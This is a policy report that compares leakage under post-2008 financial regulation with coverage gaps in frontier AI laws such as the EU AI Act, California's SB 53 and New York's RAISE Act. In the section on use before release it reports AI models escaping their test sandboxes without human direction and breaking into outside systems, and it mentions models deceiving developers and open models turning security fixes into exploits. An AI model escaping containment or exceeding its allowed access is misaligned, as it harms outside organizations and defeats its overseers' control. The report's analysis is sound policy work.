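Dollar funds based abroad provide separate evidence, because European rules let some of them impose gates or fees when their liquidity fell and exempted others that served the same sort of institutional investors. In *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, Cipriani and La Spada (2020) found that the exempt funds' daily outflows were 1.3 percentage points smaller. Retail investors in the United States did not respond to the 30% limit. They left funds whose managers also ran institutional funds with heavy withdrawals,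 so they may have been copying institutional investors.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that the possibility of gates made the run faster, but they don't show that it started the run. Exempt funds abroad also lost money, and some US funds with plenty of liquid assets had large outflows. Only one US fund's liquid assets fell below 30%, and it did not impose a gate or a fee, though withdrawals continued and it closed that summer. The run slowed after the Federal Reserve began lending to banks so that they could buy the funds' assets. This lending peaked at just over $50 billion, about 5% of the assets of prime and municipal funds.

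The SEC had heard this objection before it adopted the rule. Kara Stein, one of two commissioners who voted against it in 2014, warned that gates could increase investors' incentive to withdraw. Economists had made the same argument with a version of Diamond and Dybvig's model.

### Why the SEC dropped gates

In July 2023 the SEC removed gates except for funds that are closing down. Some fund managers wanted to keep gates but let a fund's directors decide when to use them, with no 30% limit. The SEC rejected this because investors who couldn't predict a gate might run at any sign of trouble. It also raised the minimum liquid assets that funds must hold and made those assets easier to use.

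Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee if net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets in a day and meeting them would cost more than a trivial amount. If investors withdraw $60 million from a $1 billion fund, and selling the same percentage of each of its holdings would cost 0.20% of the amount sold, the fund charges them $120,000 in total. Someone withdrawing $10,000 pays $20. Investors can't easily avoid the fee by leaving early, because they don't know how much others will withdraw that day.

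The SEC first proposed swing pricing, which lowers the share price for everyone trading on a day of net withdrawals. It switched to the fee after fund managers objected that swing pricing would make it hard to settle withdrawals on the same day.

The number of institutional prime funds fell from 33 in July 2024 to 14 in October, the month the required fee took effect, according to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Statistics* (2025). Their assets fell from $631 billion in June 2023 to $322 billion on October 2, 2024, according to ICI's *Sold Under False Pretenses*. Most of the money that left went to government funds. ICI argues that the fee is too complicated and is based on sales that a fund may never make, since funds often pay withdrawals from maturing debt. ICI represents fund managers and has an interest in attacking the rule, but the SEC's count supports its claim that many managers preferred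 to stop offering these funds.

The new rule has not yet faced a crisis like that of March 2020. The SEC also considered making investors wait for a small part of their recent balance, but did not adopt this. A company withdrawing its money might have received $97 of every $100 at once and the rest a month later, if the fund had not lost it. Investors who left early could therefore still have borne some of the fund's losses.

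### Keeping part of a securitization's risk

Before 2008, a lender could sell all its mortgages to a securitization vehicle and lose nothing when borrowers defaulted. US rules now generally require the sponsor of a securitization, whether or not it is a bank, to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. The requirement took effect in December 2015 for home loans and December 2016 for other assets.

The rule lets a sponsor keep either 5% of every class of bond or a 5% class that takes the first losses, and the effect on its incentives depends on which it chooses. Suppose a $100 million pool of loans loses $3 million. A sponsor that kept 5% of every class loses $150,000, while one that kept the $5 million first-loss class loses the whole $3 million.

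Some evidence suggests that the rule made lenders more careful. The economist Craig Furfine found that after it took effect, securitized commercial mortgages had higher interest rates and were smaller relative to the property's value and income. One would expect both changes if sponsors cared more about defaults and passed some of the cost on to borrowers.

But much of the market is outside the rule. The rule exempts home loans that meet certain federal standards, and it accepts Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guarantees in place of the required 5% as long as the government controls the two companies. In February 2018 a federal appeals court exempted most managers of collateralized loan obligations, which buy company loans. The court reasoned that managers who buy loans in the market never own them, so they have no risk to "retain".

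The European Union also applies its 5% rule to buyers. European institutions may invest in a securitization only if the seller has kept its 5% share, which gives foreign sellers who want European investors a reason to comply.

### Minimum margins when lending against securities

A margin is the gap between the value of securities and the amount a lender will advance against them. A margin of 4% instead of 1% would have limited the hedge fund in the earlier Treasury example to $25 million of bonds instead of $100 million. Lenders tend to accept small margins in good times and demand larger ones in a crisis, which forces borrowers to sell as prices are falling. Borio and colleagues criticize existing margin rules for adding to this problem, because the rules usually tie margins to recent price movements.

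In 2014 and 2015 the Financial Stability Board set minimum haircuts, the percentage by which the value of collateral must exceed the loan, to limit how far lenders loosen their terms in good times. The minimums include 4% for corporate bonds with more than ten years to run and 6% for shares in a main stock index. They cover loans to nonbanks against securities, even when the lender is also a nonbank, so a hedge fund could not escape them by switching from its bank to another lender.

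This works only if countries adopt the minimums, and Britain and the European Union held off adopting them when they introduced the final parts of Basel III. US regulators included them in a 2023 capital proposal that they later replaced, so there is little evidence of what effect they would have. The minimums also exempt government bonds, the market where borrowed money caused trouble in 2020 and 2022.

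In December 2023 the SEC required most repo against Treasury bonds to go through a clearing house, which stands between borrower and lender and sets the margin. In February 2025 it postponed the deadline for repo to June 2027. The Bank of England asked in September 2025 for views on minimum margins for repo against gilts. Such rules would make it more expensive for hedge funds to own government bonds, which could reduce the risk of sudden sales but also leave governments with fewer buyers.

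### EU rules for funds that make loans

In 2024 the European Union adopted common rules, effective from April 2026, for funds that lend directly to companies and other borrowers. A fund that mainly makes loans can have exposures of up to three times its investors' money if it locks that money in, or 1.75 times if investors can withdraw. For each €100 from investors, a fund can therefore borrow roughly €200 in the first case and €75 in the second. A fund that allows withdrawals must also convince its regulator that it can meet them.

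A fund that sells a loan it has made must generally keep 5% of the loan. This requirement resembles the one for securitizations, but it applies even if nobody turns the loan into a bond. Funds also may not make loans just to sell them.

The different borrowing limits address the objection to "same activity, same regulation", because two funds that make identical loans can face different limits depending on whether their investors can withdraw their money. The limits may have little effect at first. Most US business development companies borrow well under the limit for funds that lock investors in, and similar European funds may too. Existing funds also have until April 2029 to comply with several of the requirements. It is too early to see any effect on lending.

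### The Financial Stability Board's recommendations

In December 2023 the Financial Stability Board recommended that countries base investors' withdrawal rights on how easily a fund can sell its assets. A fund that invests mainly in liquid assets could still offer daily withdrawals. One that invests mainly in less liquid assets, such as many corporate bonds, could offer them only if departing investors paid the cost of selling. If 30% or more of a fund's assets were very hard to sell, it would have to allow withdrawals less often or require long notice.

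Jin, Kacperczyk and co-authors found in British data that corporate bond funds that charged departing investors through swing pricing or similar methods had smaller outflows in times of stress, because investors gained less by leaving first. The SEC proposed compulsory swing pricing for most US mutual funds in 2022 but left it out when it finalized other parts of the proposal in 2024.

In July 2025 the Financial Stability Board made recommendations on nonbank borrowing. Countries can choose among tools such as minimum margins, clearing houses, direct limits on a fund's borrowing and better information for the banks that lend to funds. One recommendation calls for the "same risk, same regulatory treatment". This wording drops "activity" from the older slogan and fits Borio and colleagues' argument better.

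### Why coverage stays uneven

An activity-based rule requires a regulator with authority over everyone who carries out the activity. In the United States, no single regulator has that authority over the trade in which hedge funds buy Treasury bonds and sell futures. The SEC oversees the funds' managers, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees the futures market, and bank regulators oversee the banks that lend to the funds. A rule from one of them can make part of the trade safer without changing the rest.

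A regulator's authority also stops at its national border. Many of the funds that had to sell gilts in 2022 were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, so the Bank of England could buy the gilts but could not set the funds' rules. In 2024 the Irish and Luxembourg regulators required these funds to be able to withstand a rise of three percentage points in gilt yields. The 2022 crisis had given them a strong reason to cooperate. In ordinary times a country may prefer to use lighter rules to attract funds, and the Financial Stability Board can't stop it, because the board's decisions are not legally binding.

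Regulators also often lack data on who carries out an activity, which makes it hard to apply the same rules to everyone who does. When the board surveyed its members for its 2025 monitoring report, statistical and regulatory reports had no standard definition of private credit. National authorities had to rely on substitute measures and market intelligence, and they identified private credit funds, insurers, pension funds, finance companies and trust companies as likely lenders.

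An authority that has the data may not be able to share them. Wood (2026), in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots*, reported in November that restrictions on data sharing were hampering efforts to deal with risks in government bond markets. Sharing matters because a hedge fund can borrow from banks in several countries, and each bank sees only its own loan.

Regulators who lack data can ask firms how they would behave. In an exercise that ended in November 2024, the Bank of England gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same hypothetical market shock. It combined their planned responses, then asked the firms to respond to one another's plans. Banks were less willing to provide repo funding than some funds had expected. Many firms also planned to sell sterling corporate bonds, but there were too few buyers. Testing each firm alone could have missed both problems.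 However, firms may behave differently when real money is at stake.

In December 2025 the Bank began a similar exercise for private equity and private credit, with a final report due in early 2027. The Financial Stability Board published a report on private credit in May 2026. In August its chair warned that markets were still vulnerable to a disorderly fall in prices (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*).

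## Where could AI work move when the law covers only some developers?

Laws on the most advanced AI models apply mainly to developers that use more than a set amount of computing power in training, and the American ones also consider revenue. Work could therefore move to smaller models, to firms that adapt existing ones, to other countries, or into the period before release. Lawyers and legislators have warned about several of these gaps, but nobody appears to have measured whether work has moved into them. The most serious dispute so far concerns AI agents that escaped in 2026 during testing, which developers were already doing before the laws applied.

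### What the laws count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold and below the American ones.

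| Law | Training compute, operations | Annual revenue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for systemic-risk models | More than 10²⁵ | No test | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for most duties | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for most duties | Enforcement begins in January 2027 |
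| Great American AI Act (federal) | More than 10²⁶ | Over $50 million for any duty | Discussion draft from June 2026 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable. These duties apply only if the developer places the model on the EU market, but they cover companies "inside and outside the EU", according to European Commission guidance. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 mainly postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

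California's *SB 53* (2025, text from GovBuddy) bases different duties on compute, revenue, release and internal use. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model on release and report critical safety incidents to the state. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The penalty clause, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers don't face this fine for ignoring their duties.

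Amendments in 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges doing academic research. California's law has neither provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

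### Could federal law override the states?

Congress has not overridden these laws, though it has tried more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how President Trump called for a single federal standard that November and issued an executive order on a national AI policy a month later. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can challenge such laws in court and pressure legislators. A frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

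The Great American AI Act, which a Republican and a Democrat in the House released as a draft in June 2026, would go further. For three years it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies offer and use those models. In place of the blocked laws, the act would introduce federal duties much like California's, plus regular independent audits of large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expects the ban to most affect the California and New York laws and a similar bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026. It notes that development would be hard to separate from use where a law on products requires changes to a model's training.

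The draft would also cover fewer small developers. A developer with $30 million of revenue that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations has some duties in California but would have none as a frontier developer under the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its override of state laws makes it harmful on balance as written. By September, lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, did not expect a quick result.

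### Models below the threshold

A compute threshold works only while compute is a good guide to what a model can do. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek had strong reasons to use less compute, including American limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and there is no sign that European law influenced the design.

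When AI work moves below a compute threshold, it is hard to tell whether developers are avoiding the law. A fixed threshold would also cover fewer of them if they learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the compute.

California's legislators foresaw this problem and included a finding in their law that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may in the future pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law requires a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The EU is more flexible because the Commission can designate individual models, though it must justify each designation.

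Distillation raises a related difficulty because a small model trained to imitate a larger one can acquire much of its ability with far less compute. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final law leaves them out of its definition of frontier models, according to MultiState. A distilled model can still count if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, but developers usually use distillation to avoid such a large training run. Developers have used distillation for years to make models cheaper and faster to run, so its popularity is poor evidence that they want to avoid regulation.

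### Open weights and adapted models

A developer that openly releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets others copy the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. Open release does not exempt the largest models from these laws. The EU excuses some open-source models from part of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk or those whose developers charge for them, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. In California, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer must file the same report for an open release as for the launch of a commercial chatbot.

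The rules are looser for firms that later adapt the model. In the EU, such a firm takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the cutoff is 2 × 10²⁵, twice the amount at which the EU presumes that a model trained from scratch poses a systemic risk.

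The Commission chose a high cutoff so that thousands of firms making small changes would not face rules meant for a few large developers. That aim is reasonable, but compute is a worse measure of a modification's danger than of a new model's, because a little further training can remove safeguards that took the original developer a lot of work to add.

California's text is less clear. The compute counted for a frontier model includes the original training run and any later training by the developer. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person" has used, which suggests that a firm adapting someone else's model with little compute of its own is not covered. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released, but it has no practical way to recall the copies or check what others have done to them.

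Firms were adapting open models well before any of these laws took effect, so to find leakage, a researcher would have to show that the rules caused work to move from covered developers to adapters, and no one seems to have tried.

### Developers abroad

A developer that moves to another country must still follow the EU's rules if it offers its model in the EU. The Next Web observed in July 2026 that the Act will overwhelmingly apply to companies from outside Europe. A developer can avoid these rules only by staying out of the EU market. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an exception for developers that explicitly exclude the EU. If another company builds such a developer's model into a European product, that company becomes responsible for the model instead.

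In 2024, Meta did not offer EU customers the versions of its Llama models that could process images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. This is probably the clearest observed case of a large AI developer responding to European regulation, but it is weak evidence about the AI Act because the dispute was mainly about whether Meta could train on Europeans' personal data. Withholding the models left European customers with fewer to choose from, but did not move any work.

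Regulators also have trouble getting information from developers abroad. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of one serious incident "from a corporate blog". In May 2026, officials were seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, while OpenAI had granted access to a new model of its own. A Commission spokesman said the EU would use its new enforcement powers from August to get access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Neither company had moved to avoid the EU's rules, but until August the Commission depended on their cooperation.

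A developer that left New York for another state would still be covered if its models operated in New York. MultiState thinks that limiting the law to such models could protect it from the constitutional objection that one state may not regulate another's commerce. If a court accepted that objection to either state's law, a developer's location would matter much more.

### Affiliates, investors and contractors

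A company might try to avoid a revenue test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. California prevents the simplest form of this by adding up the revenue of all affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A developer earning $50 million counts as large if it belongs to a group earning $2 billion. New York also includes affiliates. The EU has no revenue test for systemic-risk models, so dividing a company would not change whether a model is covered.

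These tests count revenue but not money raised from investors. A new developer can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it sells anything. Unless an investor controls it, that developer does not count as "large" under California's law, whatever its computing budget. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic information when it releases a model, but it wouldn't need a risk plan or have to report on internal use. A test based on the previous year's revenue also lags when a company grows quickly.

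Work could also move to contractors. In the EU, a company that outsources a model's development and then markets the model under its own name counts as the provider, so it keeps the provider's duties. California's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, but the text does not mention contractors who do the same job. Nobody has reported that developers are hiring contractors because of this gap, which affects how much the state might learn about a covered developer more than which developers are covered.

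### Use before release

The EU exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how unclear the boundary between exempt testing and real-world testing is.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox, a supposedly sealed test environment, without human direction. They then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic later reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews article, reports that the EU's AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent the companies formal requests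 for information.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, argues that the Act plainly doesn't cover testing and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent has been put into service. A Commission official replied that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Both comments appeared in Euronews and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell's reading fits the Act's definitions better, because placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face.

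More broadly, the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. If a court agreed, the Act could cover a developer that used an unreleased model for its own programming, even if nothing escaped. However, the Act's preamble says purely internal uses generally don't count if they aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights.

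However, the Act already places at least one duty on developers before release. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training is finished. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not have to argue that an escape is a kind of product launch, though it would still have to overcome the exemption.

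Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging cases one by one doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the law will need changing if the exemption turns out to cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, says the Act can't be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" around such agents.

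A very narrow exemption would also have drawbacks. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work, and that it covers some of them despite its research exceptions. A rule that treated every experiment like a product could burden university teams that have little money for lawyers.

As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not found that either company broke the law. Formal investigations could open that month or in January.

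California's law covers internal use more explicitly, but it requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. An escape counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, if a catastrophic risk leads to harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Breaking into another company's computers would probably not qualify unless it led to such harm or involved such deception.

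The escapes show that work the laws don't cover can harm outsiders. They are not evidence that anyone moved work out of coverage, because developers tested models internally long before these laws existed. Leakage, which remains a prediction, would mean that developers keep models in internal use for longer, or do more with them there, because release brings extra duties.

### Has anyone moved?

No published study appears to measure AI developers relocating, restructuring or keeping models below a threshold because of these laws. Buchak and colleagues compared US counties to estimate how much mortgage lending shifted as pressure on banks increased, but there is no close equivalent for AI. No large developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters or split itself up because of AI laws. Meta's refusal in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice did not exempt it from the Act,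 which applies to companies whether or not they sign.

The laws are probably too new for a good study of their effects. By early December 2026, the EU had been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models for only four months, and New York had not started enforcing its own. Companies plan large training runs many months ahead, so any response to the laws might not show up until models released in 2027 or later.

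There are also few developers to compare. By September the Commission had sent information requests to just over 30 AI companies worldwide, while researchers on mortgages could use millions of loan applications. Researchers could look for an unusual number of models trained with just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. But developers often keep their training compute secret, and outsiders' estimates may be too rough to show such a cluster. Researchers would also have to separate the law's effect from the effects of chip shortages and better training methods.

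The cost of complying gives some idea of how much movement to expect. California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published plans for managing risk voluntarily, so complying should cost them little. Avoiding the law by giving up a more capable model or moving a research team would almost certainly cost more. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales and imposes broader duties, so developers have a stronger reason to hold back a release there, though they would be giving up a very large market.

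California's first review of its definitions is due by January 1, 2027. The reviewers must consider whether the state's thresholds still fit the technology and whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. The law does not specifically require them to find out whether anyone has changed a model or a company to stay outside it.

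## Which lessons from bank regulation carry over to AI, and which do not?

The lessons from bank regulation that carry over to AI fairly well are to collect data on firms outside the rules and to treat affiliates as one firm. Controlling outside firms through what covered firms supply to them works less well for AI, because someone who has downloaded a model no longer needs its developer. AI also has nothing like a central bank that can step in during a crisis. Several authors have compared the two fields, mostly to argue for a particular kind of regulator. They say little about leakage, so applying the banking evidence on leakage to AI goes beyond what they claim.

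### The case for regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI laws should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. They note that a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through the company's actions after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A failure in a bank's procedures, however, can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators oversee the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think advanced AI is closer to banking, because a widely used system needs constant monitoring and because poor security or a disloyal employee can do damage whatever the model's properties. Borio and colleagues similarly argued that banks should be regulated as entities because the danger comes from a combination of activities.

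Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. They consider training compute a worse test. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. It almost certainly fell below the training-compute threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. A law that applied only once a model showed dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Rules on how AI is used would come too late for dangers that arise in training, and would burden far more firms.

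They admit that their approach misses dangerous models from smaller developers, the problem that corresponds to shadow banking, and say they lack "any very good answer" to it. A developer could also cut its spending to $990 million to escape the rule. GE Capital's history suggests that this might not be so bad, since a firm that shrinks to avoid a rule may give up what made it dangerous. But that holds only while dangerous models are expensive to build.

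*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw sharp lines between firms. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that a federal technical center write and update a definition based on capabilities. This would match the danger better than a fixed numerical threshold, but it would again give firms an incentive not to test what their models can do.

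Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a response to another piece by Ball, makes a different criticism. It objects to governing AI as a single thing, because AI has several layers and a measure that suits one may not suit another. If lawmakers ignore the layers, any risk can seem to justify sweeping oversight. This objection could also apply to company-wide rules, since they cover everything a developer does.

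### Borrowing from Basel and from FINRA

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes AI counterparts to six parts of the post-2008 banking rules. Riskier models would need more safeguards, much as riskier loans need more capital, and the most important developers would face the strictest requirements. A central body would also look for weaknesses that several developers share, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards of two companies' models. The plan covers models that developers use internally and would start as a voluntary pilot. Mehta's list of ways it could fail includes "shadow AI", which is work that strict rules push underground, and countries attracting developers by regulating less. As a remedy, Mehta suggests covering only the most advanced projects and the main suppliers of computing power, and avoiding a fixed threshold that developers could stay just below.

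The other model from finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under SEC supervision. Google, its AI chief Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent backed something similar for AI in mid-2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes compulsory membership for anyone with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The supervising agency could add firms "plainly structured to evade the rules". It would also control the threshold, because existing members would have an incentive to set it in their own favor.

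In July 2026, Tabassi and Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but that the choice of institution "was never the hard part". The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft executive order to create such a body circulated inside the administration and then lost momentum.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees FINRA's history as a warning. Congress initially let the securities industry largely govern itself. It expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and federal officials gradually took over more decisions. For AI, Cato would prefer several specialized bodies, each under a different agency, with one for cybersecurity and another for biological risks. It acknowledges that developers might then seek out the most lenient one. The Office of Thrift Supervision's reputation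 for leniency in US banking gives this concern some support.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills favors supervision, the approach bank examiners use, to manage risk without holding back innovation. But supervision can also push activity to firms it doesn't cover, as the 2013 guidance on leveraged lending did.

### How large is the cost gap?

When rules raise banks' costs, banks lose business to firms the rules don't cover, and developers covered by an AI law could lose business in the same way. Thomas says the cost of taking part in a self-regulatory body would "pale beside frontier-scale compute" but gives no figures, and reliable cost figures for existing laws are hard to find.

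A rough calculation supports the claim that compliance costs would drive away fewer customers in AI than in banking. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for the cost of a good AI engineer. A developer that hired 20 of them for compliance would spend $20 million, or 2% of a $1 billion development budget. A bank that charges an extra 0.20 percentage points on a 4% loan raises its price by 5%, and its customers can get identical dollars elsewhere. AI users also care about what a model can do, so fewer of them should switch over a 2% difference in cost.

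The delay caused by safety rules could matter more to AI developers than the expense. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an earlier proposal for a body like FINRA, argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs for its next model. If a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival that the rules don't cover, a two-month safety review uses up half its lead, unless the rival was waiting to copy the released model.

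California's law requires developers to publish and report, but not to wait for approval, so it probably gives them little reason to stay outside the rules. Under Thomas's proposal, models would have to pass safety tests before anyone could use them. Developers would then have a much stronger reason to stay outside the rules if they could still reach the same customers.

### Can users switch to similar models?

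The best evidence on substitution compares open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how well both kinds carry out a simulated cyberattack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

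| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases | Cost, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 and $85 per attempt |

The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cyber skills at 6 to 7 months. In May it had put the gap in general ability at four months. The two organizations use different tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap has started to widen again.

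Neither sorted models by whether a law covers them, and AI laws do cover the largest open-weight models. Still, judging by the figures, substitution seems to depend on what the user wants. A company that needs the best available model can't download an equal one, but a criminal who would be content with the hacking ability of six months ago can download a model that has it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

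In banking, the harm from leakage depends largely on how much lending moves to shadow banks. With AI, a single copy of a dangerous model could cause great harm, even if 99% of users stay with regulated developers.

### Do outsiders depend on covered firms?

Nonbanks borrow from banks, which gives bank regulators some influence over firms they don't supervise. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI developers not covered by regulation rely on those that are, but it probably depends on what the covered developers provide.

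A firm that builds its product on a closed model needs continued access, which the developer can cut off, much as a warehouse lender can stop funding a mortgage company. Once a firm has downloaded an open-weight model, it needs nothing more from the developer, and AISI points out that the developer can never withdraw the model.

AI is easier to control than lending in one respect, because training a leading model takes large sums of money and tens of thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can supply. A shadow bank, by contrast, can raise cash from any investor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. A developer that stayed outside the rules would then be unable to compete at the frontier, whereas a nonbank that stays outside bank rules loses only insured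 deposits and central bank support.

This advantage may not last. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow the most advanced work because progress came mainly from larger training runs, which need a lot of computing power and energy. If progress depends less on scale, more developers can take part and will be harder for regulators to spot. The need for chips also limits who can train a leading model much more than it limits who can use a similar one later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

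### Who bears the loss when an outsider causes harm?

If an uncovered AI developer causes harm, its victims bear the loss unless they can make someone else pay. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law already imposes a duty of reasonable care, but victims who win a lawsuit can't recover more than the developer and its insurers have. If an uninsured developer with $50 million causes $1 billion of damage, at least $950 million of the loss falls on the victims or on taxpayers. Like a bank with very little capital, a small developer keeps the profits from a risk while others bear most of the losses.

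The Federal Reserve in 2020 and the Bank of England in 2022 calmed markets by buying bonds. Mehta points out that no equivalent intervention exists for a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, if it starts to spread. Panic drives bank runs, so a believable promise of cash can stop them. An AI agent that disables a hospital's computers does the same harm whether or not anyone panics.

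In an emergency, governments can have a closed model shut down. Thomas reports that after Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and later lifted them. Such an order could not recall an open-weight model. AISI sees the months before open models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. That time may be the closest thing AI has to a bank's liquidity reserve. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack in case dangerous models become widespread.

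### Collecting data beyond the covered firms

Irani and colleagues could follow company loans from banks to nonbanks because US regulators kept a register of who owned each loan. A similar register for AI would include developers just below the thresholds and firms that adapt or host large models. It could record little more than the size of each training run, the model it started from and where the finished model runs. The outer limit of its coverage could follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which, for a different purpose, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Given the gaps that AISI and Epoch AI measured, this definition would include the leading open-weight models.

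The main objection is that the compute figures developers report might be wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that EU, US and UK policies have relied on these figures. None of the three has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has stayed below a threshold by using distillation or splitting its training.
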